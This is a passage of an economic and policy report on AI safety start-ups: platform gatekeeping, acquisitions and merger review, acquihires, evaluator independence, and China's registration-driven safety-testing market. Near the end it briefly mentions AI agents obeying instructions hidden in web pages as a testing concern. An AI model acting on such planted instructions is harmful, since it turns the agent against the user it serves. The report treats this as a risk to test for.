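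Apple copied a type of safety product and restricted the companies that sold it, so the same could happen to an AI assistant for children. But one dispute is weak evidence of a general pattern, and Apple's concern about the tool was serious.

There is even less evidence about AI for high-risk professions. A company that sells an assistant to hospitals or law firms usually negotiates with them directly, so app-store rankings matter less to it. The cloud company that hosts its product is a bigger risk, especially if that company sells a competing assistant. Small firms may keep quiet about bad treatment because they need the platform's cooperation, so the lack of complaints is only weak evidence that platforms treat them fairly.

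### Safety rules and pretexts

Platforms reply that controlling access protects their users. A store that admitted every app would give dishonest sellers the same access as careful ones. App review catches some malicious software before anyone installs it, and age checks can keep young children away from sexual chatbots. Apple now also requires apps to get a user's explicit permission before sharing personal data with an outside AI company.

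Platforms apply these checks unevenly. In January 2026 three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and its chatbot Grok from their stores because people were using Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. Both companies kept the apps available at the time, although both had removed smaller apps for creating fake nudes.

Three questions help distinguish a genuine safety rule from a pretext for excluding competitors. Does the platform apply the rule to its own products and to powerful partners? Has it produced evidence of the risk? Could a milder measure deal with the risk?

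Meta's WhatsApp ban did badly on all three. Meta said chatbots strained systems not designed for them. That claim is more about reliability than safety, but the same questions apply. The Italian authority found that Meta had offered no real proof that WhatsApp couldn't host the chatbots. Rival chatbots sent less than 1 percent of WhatsApp's daily messages, and Meta AI and business bots continued to run on the same infrastructure. OpenAI had offered money and staff to support the service, and Luzia's owner had suggested exempting certain types of message, but Meta accepted neither proposal. The Commission also rejected the technical argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

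Apple's treatment of parental-control apps is a more mixed case. The apps posed a real privacy risk, but Apple later allowed them under strict conditions, which showed that a milder rule was possible. The original restrictions also helped Apple's own competing product. The rule was probably a genuine precaution that went too far, but whatever Apple's motive, it harmed any company that lost its customers before the rule was relaxed.

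It is sometimes hard to judge whether a platform applies its rules equally. Apple's rule on sharing data with outside AI companies, though it looks neutral, burdens a small assistant that rents its model from OpenAI more than Google's Gemini app, which uses Google's own model. The unequal burden doesn't make the rule a pretext, because sending a child's messages to another company adds a privacy risk. A platform may also have evidence that would help attackers if published, but it can show that evidence to a regulator in confidence, as Meta did with part of its technical case in Italy.

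Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper that restricts access to protect its system must show that the restriction is strictly necessary and proportionate. American courts require the excluded company to prove more. In 2023 a federal appeals court accepted security and privacy as valid reasons for Apple's control of iPhone apps. It ruled against the game maker Epic on this point partly because Epic had not proved that a less restrictive system would work as well. Small ventures would do better under the European rule, since the platform holds most of the evidence.

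A platform should be able to remove an app that is harming people without first justifying the decision. The three questions are better suited to lasting bans. If several AI companions for teenagers had encouraged self-harm, an app store could reasonably suspend every such app that day. If the ban were still in force six months later, the store should be able to explain why it exempted its own companion, or why age checks and independent testing would not have been enough for the others.

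## Do acquisitions by large firms harm innovation, and can regulators stop them?

Large firms sometimes buy a young company and discontinue its product to protect their own sales. The best evidence of this comes from the drug industry, and economists still disagree about whether acquisitions by large technology firms reduce innovation overall. Regulators can block a harmful deal, but many acquisitions of small AI companies fall below the size that triggers a mandatory review or are structured in ways the law doesn't cover. No regulator in the United States, the UK or the EU appears to have treated the loss of an independent AI evaluator as a harm.

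### Products that end after a sale

Suppose a drug company earns $100 million from the only treatment for a disease. A start-up is working on a rival drug that would cost $20 million to finish. If the rival drug reached the market, it would earn the start-up $50 million and cut the older company's earnings to $40 million. A single owner of both drugs would earn $110 million.

Finishing the drug would cost 20. The start-up would do it to earn 50, but the older company would not, because its total earnings would rise by only 10. But it would pay up to 60 to avoid losing sales, and the project is worth only 30 to the start-up after costs. Both companies therefore gain if the older one buys the project and ends it, which leaves patients with one expensive drug.

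In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for this pattern in more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They called an acquired project "overlapping" if the buyer already had a drug or project in the same therapeutic class with the same mechanism. Overlapping projects had a 13.4 percent chance of further development in a given year, compared with 17.5 percent for other acquired projects.

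That gap gives an estimate of how common killer acquisitions are. The estimate assumes that killer acquirers never develop the drug and that all other overlapping buyers develop it at the usual 17.5 percent rate. For the average to be 13.4 percent, killer acquisitions must make up 23.4 percent of overlapping purchases. Overlapping purchases were 22.7 percent of the total, so about 5.3 percent of all purchases, or 46 a year, were killer acquisitions. A comparison with drugs that nobody bought raises the estimate to 7.4 percent.

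Cunningham and colleagues also tested more innocent explanations. If buyers were picking up failing projects cheaply, overlapping deals would have had lower prices, but they did not. If buyers mainly wanted the scientists, more inventors would have moved to the buyer than the 22 percent who did. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the price at which American law required companies to notify the authorities, which suggests that some buyers were avoiding scrutiny.

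The evidence on software is harder to interpret. *Mergers in the digital economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) studied the 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. The buyers discontinued more than 60 percent of the acquired products, and were more likely to do so when the company was young or close to the buyer's main business. The data couldn't show whether a buyer discontinued a product because the product had failed, because the buyer had only wanted the technology, or to remove a competitor.

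The definition of "discontinued" also inflates the figure. Gautier and Lamesch counted a product as discontinued once the buyer stopped supplying it under its original brand name. Palo Alto Networks folded Protect AI's product into Prisma AIRS, so it would count as discontinued even though customers can still buy it.

Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, found that the same five firms had discontinued 46 of the 56 AI products they bought between 2015 and 2021, or 82 percent, compared with about 61 percent across all industries. They thought the most likely explanation was that buyers of AI companies care more about the technology than the product.

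A purchase can also change what competitors do. Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*, followed 54 Android apps that the five firms acquired between 2015 and 2019. Half of them closed. Makers of similar apps became 2.8 percentage points less likely to release an update in a given quarter, and fewer new apps entered the affected markets. Some developers moved their effort to their other apps, so part of the lost innovation reappeared elsewhere.

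Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025), in *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, reached a more favourable conclusion about technology deals than the drug study, which Ederer also co-wrote. They examined 1,190 start-up purchases by the five firms and the hardware companies Cisco, Intel and Qualcomm. Patenting in the affected fields usually continued to rise after a purchase, and other companies cited the acquired patents more often than comparable ones. On average, more than half of the acquired staff left within three years. Citations rose more where more staff left, perhaps because they took their knowledge to new employers.

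However, patents are a poor measure of innovation for most safety ventures. Most of the start-ups in that study had no patents, and an evaluator's most valuable product may be a public report.

### Venture funding after a purchase

Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020), in *Kill Zone*, explained how a generous purchase by an incumbent could discourage new start-ups. Early users of a new platform must spend time learning it. If they expect the incumbent to buy the platform and add its best features to the product they already use, they may as well wait. The start-up then has fewer users when it negotiates a sale, so it gets a lower price, and investors who expect that price won't fund it.

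One study examined nine software purchases of more than $500 million each, seven by Google and two by Facebook. In the three years after a purchase, investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40 percent relative to all venture investment in software, and the number of deals fell by more than 20 percent. After 178 large software purchases by other companies, investment by the same measure rose by more than 40 percent.

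Nine deals is a very small sample. The comparison with other buyers is also less clear than it looks, because funding fell after their deals too, though less sharply, in a regression that included all the purchases. Kamepalli and colleagues now present only the theory in their abstract.

In *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups*, Bauer and Prado summarise their 2022 study of 32,367 venture deals and 392 start-up purchases by five big tech firms from 2010 to 2020. The number of venture deals worldwide rose by 20.1 percent in the four quarters after a purchase in the same industry segment. Total funding in Europe rose by 130.6 percent, although the number of European deals did not rise significantly. The effects usually faded after a few quarters.

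Both results could be right. Investors may rush into a field after a large purchase because it shows that buyers exist, then leave when the biggest buyer no longer needs another company. Funding could therefore be higher after one year and lower after three. Kamepalli and colleagues also looked at very large deals and close rivals, while Bauer and Prado looked at deals of all sizes and broader segments. A segment can attract more money even if investors avoid the few companies most like the one that was sold.

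Other large studies also reach different results, so sample size can't explain all of the disagreement. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2024) found that purchases by large platforms increased venture activity about as much as purchases by other large companies did. *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation* (Gugler, Szücs and Wohak, 2023) examined several hundred purchases and found a clear fall in investment and mixed effects on patenting.

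*'Killer Acquisitions' Reexamined* calls the support for both killer acquisitions and kill zones meagre. That is fair for kill zones in software, but too dismissive of the evidence on killer acquisitions from the drug industry, which rules out several other explanations. ITIF's *Big Tech Acquisition of Tech Start-Ups Encourages Greater Venture Capital Activity* (2023) errs in the other direction by treating the rise in venture deals as a rise in innovation, since more investment in a field can simply fund copies of the same product.

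### The prospect of a buyout

A ban on acquisitions could stop some start-ups from being founded. Suppose a start-up costs 15 to launch and has a 20 percent chance of being sold for 100 and a 5 percent chance of independent success worth 200. Its expected value is 20 from a sale plus 10 from independent success, so the founder goes ahead. Without the possibility of a sale, the expected value is only 10, and the founder doesn't start the firm.

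But the example assumes that a start-up that can't be sold is worthless, and some would survive and grow. Without buyouts, the founder breaks even if the chance of independent success rises from 5 to 7.5 percent, which requires only one in eight of the start-ups that would have been sold to succeed alone.

Kamepalli and colleagues argue that the prospect of a sale can also lower a start-up's value. If customers hold back because they expect a buyout, the sale price might fall to 40 and the chance of independent success to 3 percent. The start-up is then worth 14 (8 from a possible sale and 6 from independence), which is less than the cost of launching it.

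A narrower rule would do less damage than a ban. Suppose regulators blocked sales to the dominant company but the founder still had a 12 percent chance of selling to another buyer for 80. The expected value would be 19.6, which is enough to launch.

*Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets* (Eisfeld, 2025) estimates a model of business software markets in which founders anticipate a possible sale. In its simulations, banning all start-up acquisitions reduced the number of new firms by about 16 percent in the average market, while blocking only high-priced deals by incumbents slightly increased it. These are probably the most relevant estimates for guardrails and red-teaming platforms, which are business software, but they depend on the model's assumptions about founders.

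Restricting acquisitions can raise welfare, however, even if fewer people start companies as a result. Roldan-Blanco, Schmitz and Fons-Rosen (2026) modelled the whole American economy and found that banning only killer acquisitions would bring almost no gain in welfare. A high tax on all start-up purchases, which cut the number of purchases by more than half, raised welfare by the equivalent of a 0.48 percent increase in consumption. People started companies at a lower rate under the tax, but existing firms innovated more and a larger share of start-up ideas reached the market.

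The argument that the prospect of a buyout encourages people to start companies applies less well to evaluators. Many of their founders want to reduce the risks of AI more than they want to sell a company, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. Even if the prospect of a sale led people to start more evaluators, some might be less willing to publish bad news about a likely buyer.

### What carries over to safety tools

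Most safety tools complement the buyer's product instead of competing with it, so the drug findings apply only partly. Gautier and Lamesch argue that a buyer is better off keeping a product that strongly complements its own.

Only three of the 18 safety ventures in the earlier count closed their products to outside customers, compared with the 82 percent that Bottan and Gautier found for AI products. Part of the difference comes from Bottan and Gautier's stricter definition, and some of the safety deals are very recent. The buyers also differ. Most of the safety ventures were bought by security vendors, which wanted products to sell. Meanwhile, start-ups no more than three years old with at most 50 staff fell from 32 percent of the five large technology firms' purchases in 2015 to 2019 to 8 percent from 2020 to July 2025.

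A kill zone can also affect start-ups whose products complement a platform. Kamepalli and colleagues separated the nine deals by type and found that funding fell by 76 percent for start-ups similar to the acquired substitutes and by 34 percent for those similar to the acquired complements. They suggest that once a dominant platform has bought a complement, the makers of similar products lose their most likely buyer and perhaps their customers. Where several platforms compete, the others may want a similar product of their own, so funding for its makers could rise or fall.

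Interpretability firms have fewer likely buyers than guardrail makers, so a single acquisition could affect the remaining firms more. For example, if OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Anthropic and Google might have relied on their own research teams instead of buying another start-up.

Evaluators don't fit either category. Their reports can help or hurt sales of a developer's model. A developer that owned the evaluator would want to keep the tests, which help it fix problems, but might want to withhold unfavourable reports. By the measures used in every study described here, such a purchase would look harmless, because the product would still exist, the staff would still be working, and investors might even fund more evaluators in the hope of another sale. None of the studies measured whether the acquired company could still criticise its owner.

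### Filing thresholds

American companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of deals worth more than $133.9 million (the 2026 threshold) and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. A sale at either of Promptfoo's reported valuations, $86 million or $119 million, would not have required a filing.

Whether a deal must be reported depends on the price paid, which OpenAI did not disclose. The deal would have passed the threshold if OpenAI had paid 56 percent more than the lower valuation, or 13 percent more than the higher one. Even then, it might have been exempt, because in deals of up to $535.5 million, the sale of a non-manufacturing company generally requires a filing only if the company has at least $26.8 million in assets. Promptfoo had raised only about $23.4 million and had presumably spent some of it.

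The American authorities can investigate smaller deals, but only if they learn about them. According to an FTC study cited by Affeldt and Kesler, the five large technology firms made 616 unreported purchases worth at least $1 million between 2010 and 2019, excluding deals made only for staff or patents. A purchase of Goodfire by OpenAI would have been far too large for the authorities to miss.

The EU's main test is less suited to start-up acquisitions, because at least two of the companies involved must each have more than €250 million in annual revenue within the EU. Germany and Austria also consider the purchase price, but their thresholds of €400 million and €200 million are far above Promptfoo's last valuation.

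The European Commission tried to fill this gap by reviewing deals referred to it by national authorities that had no power to review the deals themselves. It used this method against Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines that was buying Grail, a cancer-test company with no revenue in Europe. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not accept such referrals.

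Some national authorities can call in smaller deals and still refer them to the Commission, as Italy did when Nvidia bought Run:ai, whose software divides work among AI chips. The Commission still cannot review most other small deals. The reporting duty that revealed Apple's purchase of WhyLabs gives the Commission information but no power to block a deal.

The Commission began revising its merger guidelines in May 2025, including how to assess effects on innovation. Better guidelines could help it recognise a harmful purchase of a small company, but they can't give it the power to review a deal that the law doesn't cover.

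Britain has gone further. Since January 2025, its competition authority has been able to review a purchase by a company that has at least a third of some UK market and more than £350 million in UK revenue. The target needs a sufficient connection to the UK, but it can have almost no revenue and doesn't have to compete with the buyer. OpenAI might well meet the thresholds for buyers, and a London evaluator would have the necessary connection.

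### Acquihires and investments

A large company can also absorb a start-up without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of the roughly 70 staff of Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi, and paid the company $650 million. Fridman (2026) argues that the deal affected competition in nearly the same way as an ordinary purchase, but neither company notified the American authorities. ProMarket calls such a deal a "quasi-merger" because it combines hiring a start-up's staff with licensing its technology. The licence fee mainly goes to the start-up's investors.

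American merger filing rules cover purchases of shares and assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally does not, and hiring people does not count as buying assets. The consultancy ML Strategies says it is unclear whether existing statutes cover some acquihires.

In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would examine whether companies were designing these deals to escape review, according to Consilium Law. The same month, another commissioner, Mark Meador, described a practice of "buy and kill but for the skill", according to Analysis Group's *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*. But in June, Fridman was still calling on regulators to close the loophole.

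Closing the filing gap would not stop every harmful deal, because the authorities might still approve some that were filed. But it would at least give them time to ask why the buyer wanted the team. For instance, a developer might hire interpretability researchers partly to keep them from a competitor, even if they would have done more useful work at the competitor.

Acquihires may also change the founder's calculation described earlier. The think tank FAS worries that they will deprive venture funds of the large returns they need from their most successful companies, so the funds will invest less in new ones. The size of the effect depends on how a deal treats investors. Hutchinson (2026) describes Meta's $14 billion investment in Scale AI, which supplies training data, as a friendlier form of acquihire for Scale's existing investors because it aligned their interests better with Meta's.

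European and British authorities have reviewed several AI deals that were not ordinary purchases. The table includes Nvidia's ordinary purchase of Run:ai for comparison.

| Deal | Authority | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | UK | Cleared, September 2024 | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Microsoft and Inflection | EU | Closed, September 2024 | National authorities withdrew their referrals after the Illumina judgment |
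| Amazon's investment in Anthropic | UK | Outside its powers, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google's investment in Anthropic | UK | Outside its powers, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | EU | Cleared, December 2024 | Customers had other software to choose from |
| Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | UK | Outside its powers, March 2025 | Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |

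The Inflection decision is the most useful precedent. The British authority cleared the deal, but it held that hiring a team and licensing its technology could together amount to a merger. A developer that hired an evaluator's staff and licensed its tests could therefore face a review in Britain. Anthropic's hiring of the Humanloop team would be harder to review as a merger, since Anthropic said it took no assets or intellectual property.

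In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received rights such as a share of revenue, consultation on some decisions and a degree of exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change cloud provider and could give the cloud companies sensitive information, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

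Counting only acquisitions misses many of the ties between large and small companies. In *Google's hidden empire*, Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) identified more than 6,000 companies that Google had acquired, supported or invested in. They blame antitrust authorities for paying too little attention to the power a company can gain over its suppliers and customers. A developer that buys a minority stake in an evaluator could gain this kind of power without an acquisition for regulators to block.

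### Undoing a deal later

Authorities can challenge a purchase years after approving it, but the Meta case shows how hard it is to win. The FTC let Facebook, now Meta, buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In 2020 it sued to undo both deals, arguing that Facebook had bought the companies to protect a monopoly. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC because it had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly. He found that Meta was by then competing with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

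The ruling shows that a market can change so much during a long delay that the original question no longer decides the case, so the purchases may still have been harmful when Facebook made them. Delay would be even worse if a developer bought an evaluator. A court could order a sale five years later, but nobody could go back and test the models released in the meantime.

The FTC now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. It used to bring many challenges before its own administrative court as well. The Justice Department has introduced a faster form of merger review, which lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* see as friendly to business. Given these changes, a weak or unusual argument about the value of independent testing would probably not succeed without solid evidence.

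### Could the law protect an evaluator's independence?

Regulators could probably block some purchases of evaluators under current competition law, but the public's loss of an independent opinion would not be sufficient grounds. American law prohibits a purchase that may substantially lessen competition, and the British and EU tests are similar. Regulators would therefore have to show that the deal weakened competition among developers, evaluators or both.

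A competition authority could make two arguments against the purchase of Larkfield, the hypothetical evaluator that tested four developers' models until one of them bought it. The first is that the other three developers lose a supplier, which is a form of foreclosure if they can't find an equally good one. The second is that the buyer may learn what Larkfield knows about their unreleased models. Authorities already recognise both kinds of harm. But the first argument would be weak if the three developers could easily hire METR or Apollo instead, and the buyer could answer the second by promising to keep the old test records separate.

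The authority could make a more ambitious argument that safety is part of a model's quality, which competition law already covers along with price. Suppose hospitals choose between models partly based on Larkfield's reports. If the reports stop being credible, developers have less reason to compete on safety. The authority would still need evidence that customers had used the reports, and it might struggle to find any for many technical evaluations.

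In *Slack Acquisitions*, Corradi argues that authorities should count it as a harm when a buyer lets a start-up's line of research stagnate, and should ask buyers to say more about how they plan to integrate the company. These changes could protect an unusual interpretability method, but they would do less for Larkfield, whose research flourished under its new owner.

British media law is a closer model because ministers can intervene in a newspaper merger to protect the range of independent voices, even if the merger does not harm competition. With Parliament's approval, they can also add new public-interest grounds, as they did for financial stability during the 2008 banking crisis and for the response to public health emergencies in 2020. A ground for independent AI testing would let a minister block a developer's purchase of an evaluator, or require the buyer to guarantee the evaluator's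 right to publish.

A minister could abuse such a power to favour a particular company. The power would have to let a developer buy an evaluator that is running out of money and has no other bidder.

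## Is the position of safety ventures different in China?

Safety ventures in China are in a different position mainly because of the state. Chinese rules require companies to register public AI services, so small firms can earn money by helping applicants prepare. State-linked institutes also run tests, issue certificates and write standards, while the large platforms sell testing services. A Chinese evaluator can be independent of the developers it judges but has much less room to be independent of the government.

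### The testers

RealAI, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is probably the closest Chinese equivalent of Gray Swan. It sells adversarial testing, content filtering and monitoring after launch, and often publishes AI safety research. A competitor, BotSmart, tests models for "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to judge other models' answers. Both companies also have businesses unrelated to safety, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. BotSmart, for example, sells a pen that translates text.

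RealAI wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had. The developer SenseTime has signed a cooperation agreement with it, but the agreement may involve little money. It is unclear whether safety work is RealAI's main source of income or a sideline.

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, publishes assessments of frontier models. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August the consultancy reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

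The best-known state-linked tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes how companies register for its tests and receive certificates. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the government supports, trains its own models and runs OpenCompass, a testing framework with hundreds of benchmarks.

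China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing organisations. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, thought the association had leading experts but faced obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence.

The platforms Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase also sell testing services similar to RealAI's, often built by extending their cybersecurity products. The developer Zhipu uses NetEase to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. Apollo or METR might do this kind of work for an American developer, but NetEase is a large internet company best known for video games.

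ByteDance also has a new top-level department for AI data and safety, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Most of the work TechNode lists is about data, such as cleaning it and checking its quality, so the department may do less safety testing than its name implies.

### Demand from registration

A company must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. ChinaTalk counted more than 6,000 filings by March 2026, including 67 from Alibaba. An applicant submits a safety report of over 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. Its model must also refuse forbidden questions, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, without refusing ordinary ones.

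TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out the assessment in a 2024 document. A model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of acceptable ones. Companies could run the assessment themselves or hire an outside firm before the regulator reviewed their application, so the rules created demand for assessments but not necessarily for independent ones.

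Private firms earn money by helping developers register chatbots with the regulator. A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student founder and asked sellers on the shopping site Taobao for this service. The sellers quoted between ¥15,000 and ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000). One promised to write the documents in 15 working days while the client improved the model, and to refund the whole fee if the regulator rejected the application.

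The refund is good for the client, but the seller keeps its fee only if the product passes review. This makes the seller more like an adviser helping the client pass than an independent auditor. An evaluator paid this way would have a strong reason to overlook problems the regulator was unlikely to notice.

Applicants have good reasons to pay. A review takes two to five months, and a company that fails may have to start again, which can delay its launch by up to a year. Many cities also offer registered companies subsidies or cheap computing, sometimes worth more than a million yuan. Most of these schemes have further conditions, so a small start-up can't count on the money.

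The market for help with registration paperwork is still small. If every one of 6,000 filings had brought a vendor ¥80,000, the total would be ¥480 million, or about $66 million, spread over several years. The real figure is probably far lower, since large companies such as Alibaba presumably file without a vendor's help. BotSmart put China's "AI safety market" at ¥89 billion in 2024 alone, about 185 times as much, so it must have counted much more than registration. Its forecast is also inconsistent: growth from ¥89 billion in 2024 to ¥242 billion in 2028 would be about 28 percent a year, but BotSmart gives the rate as 22.3 percent.

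Open models reduce the demand further, because a start-up can build on a Chinese model that has already passed review and then has less to test. ChinaTalk also found that regulators concentrated on political and social content and had responded little to poor results on more dangerous kinds of misuse. The registration rules therefore create much less business for a firm that specialises in biological risks or deceptive models than for one that compiles lists of banned words.

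This may be starting to change. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged biological risks and loss of control. TC260 has proposed standards for testing AI agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Financial regulators are drafting rules that would require banks and insurers to file their use of outside models with the internet regulator, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

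Agents could matter most to firms like RealAI. A list of banned words can't show whether an agent will pay the wrong supplier or obey instructions hidden in a web page. ChinaTalk expects regulators to hold companies liable for what their agents do and leave them to solve the technical problem. Companies would then have a reason to buy tests that find real faults, because a certificate would be of little use after an expensive accident.

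### Purchases and the Manus case

Large Chinese platforms often buy stakes in AI companies without taking them over. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in the model developers Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. A small evaluator may therefore be testing a developer that its own cloud provider partly owns.

None of the 18 safety ventures in the earlier count was Chinese. This is weak evidence that Chinese platforms do not buy such firms, because much of the count relies on English-language lists, which could easily miss a small Chinese acquisition.

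The state also decides who may buy Chinese start-ups. Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, began at a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 the start-up turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Meta bought Manus for $2 billion that December. Beijing blocked the deal on national security grounds a few months later, even though Meta had already completed it, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

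China's economic planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, and by August 2026 Tencent and other former shareholders had bought the company back, as reported in Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Under the plan reported in July, Tencent would become the largest single shareholder but would not control the company, according to DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus*. Manus was to stay in Singapore as a separate business.

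China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the reversal rare. China undid the purchase in less than eight months, whereas the American case over Instagram and WhatsApp took five years to reach a ruling. But Beijing acted on national security grounds, and blocking an American platform gave a Chinese one a larger role, so the reversal doesn't show that China would protect a start-up from a powerful domestic buyer.

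A Chinese safety venture might face the same obstacle if Cisco or Check Point wanted to buy it. Manus was far more prominent than most guardrail makers, and officials might ignore a smaller sale. Still, founders and investors now have to consider that a foreign sale could fail even after it closes, and that moving to Singapore may not help. If foreign buyers stay away, a founder who wants to sell will depend more on the platforms, which can offer less.

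A stock market listing is another exit. Shanghai's STAR Market accepts companies that have not made a profit, but valuations there are well below those abroad, and Beijing is reluctant to let leading firms list overseas, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The paper also found that central and local governments want shares in start-ups, but companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

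### Free tools and cheap models

Chinese platforms give away safety software much as American ones do. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scans the software a company runs its AI on for known weaknesses. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, is a family of filter models that anyone can download and use commercially. It sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial, works in 119 languages, and has a version that checks a reply while the main model is still writing it. It also has a category for politically sensitive topics, which is useful to a company preparing to register.

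State-linked researchers publish tools as well. After an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026, the Beijing AI Safety Institute produced a security audit tool for it, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A start-up with the same idea would have had to compete with the platforms and the institute.

A price war among model developers makes the problem worse. In May 2024 ByteDance priced its main Doubao model at ¥0.8 per million input tokens, Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent, and Baidu made two models free. At ByteDance's price, a company sending 500 million tokens a month would have paid ¥400, or about $55. A safety vendor would struggle to persuade that company to pay several thousand yuan a month for a filter.

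Registration partly protects vendors from these prices. A four-month delay because a chatbot answered a forbidden question could cost a company far more than a good filter. Qwen3Guard is free, but a company that uses it still needs someone to write the safety report and deal with the regulator. A small firm can download the filter, add those services and charge for the package.

### Doubao and WeChat

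In December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of an assistant that could operate a phone for its user. It came on a phone made by ZTE and could, for example, compare a product's price across several shopping apps. The assistant read the screen and simulated taps, so it could use apps without their developers' cooperation.

Within days, some users were logged out of WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, or could not log in. ByteDance then switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Tencent said it had taken no special action and that existing security controls might have caused the problem. Users also had trouble with Alibaba's apps, and ByteDance limited what the assistant could do in banking apps and some games.

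The security concern was real, because software that can read every screen and press every button could expose private messages or send a payment to the wrong person. But Tencent also plans its own agent for WeChat, so it has a commercial reason to keep out a rival's agent.

Tencent's later conduct suggests it had milder options. By June 2026 several phone makers were working with WeChat on AI agents, with Honor among the first, according to a Caixin headline. An agent can apparently work with WeChat under an agreement with Tencent, which is safer than simulating a user's taps but still lets Tencent decide who gets access.

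WeChat sometimes enforces its rules against its owner, Tencent. In February 2026 it blocked promotional links from Tencent's own chatbot, Yuanbao, before blocking similar links from Alibaba's. Meta, by contrast, kept its own assistant on WhatsApp when it banned rival assistants.

The dispute was between two very large companies, and no safety venture is known to have lost access because of it. ByteDance could survive the setback because it has its own apps and hundreds of millions of users. A small company with a more cautious phone assistant, such as one that asked before every payment, would need the same permission from Tencent and have much less to offer in return.

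For some consumer products in China, the government decides what is allowed before platforms do. IAPP reports that China has banned AI partners for minors and that some major platforms have suspended human-like role-play features while they review new rules. Under such a ban, a company couldn't launch a carefully designed companion for lonely teenagers, even if it performed well in tests.

### Competition enforcement

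The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, has strong powers over platforms. In 2021 it fined Alibaba ¥18.2 billion for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites, and blocked a game-streaming merger that would have strengthened Tencent. Since 2022 the regulator has been able to require companies to report a deal below the usual size thresholds if the deal may restrict competition. Like the British authority, it could therefore examine a platform's purchase of a start-up with almost no revenue.

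The authority has also intervened in price competition. In February 2026, while the platforms were spending heavily to attract users to their chatbots, it summoned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and others and told them to follow the rules on promotions. A month earlier it had opened an investigation into the travel site Trip.com.

These cases concerned shopping, streaming, travel and promotions, so they are weak evidence of how the authority would treat a platform that bought a safety tester or gave away a rival filter. The Alibaba case is the most useful precedent. If Tencent required companies to use its security software before letting their agents into WeChat, the requirement would resemble the exclusive terms Alibaba imposed on merchants.

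### Platform or state?

| Work | Specialist firms | Platforms | State-linked bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration documents | Taobao sellers, RealAI, BotSmart | Baidu, ByteDance, NetEase | The regulator reviews them |
| Testing and filtering | RealAI, BotSmart | Baidu, ByteDance, NetEase; free tools from Tencent and Alibaba | Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass |
| Certificates | – | – | CAICT |
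| Published results on frontier risks | Concordia AI | – | CAICT, mostly without naming models |

In China, a firm that sells filters or compliance services competes mainly with platforms, while one that wants to sell trusted assessments competes more with the state. Even if RealAI ran a better test than CAICT, many customers would still prefer a certificate from CAICT because it is under a ministry. An American certifier such as AIUC has to earn its reputation, but it has no government rival of that kind.

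CAICT can more easily get companies to take part because it works with China's AI Industry Alliance. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, the benchmarking group SuperCLUE published its first safety benchmark in September 2023, seven months before CAICT's first results. But by 2025, CAICT's benchmark was clearly the most regularly updated.

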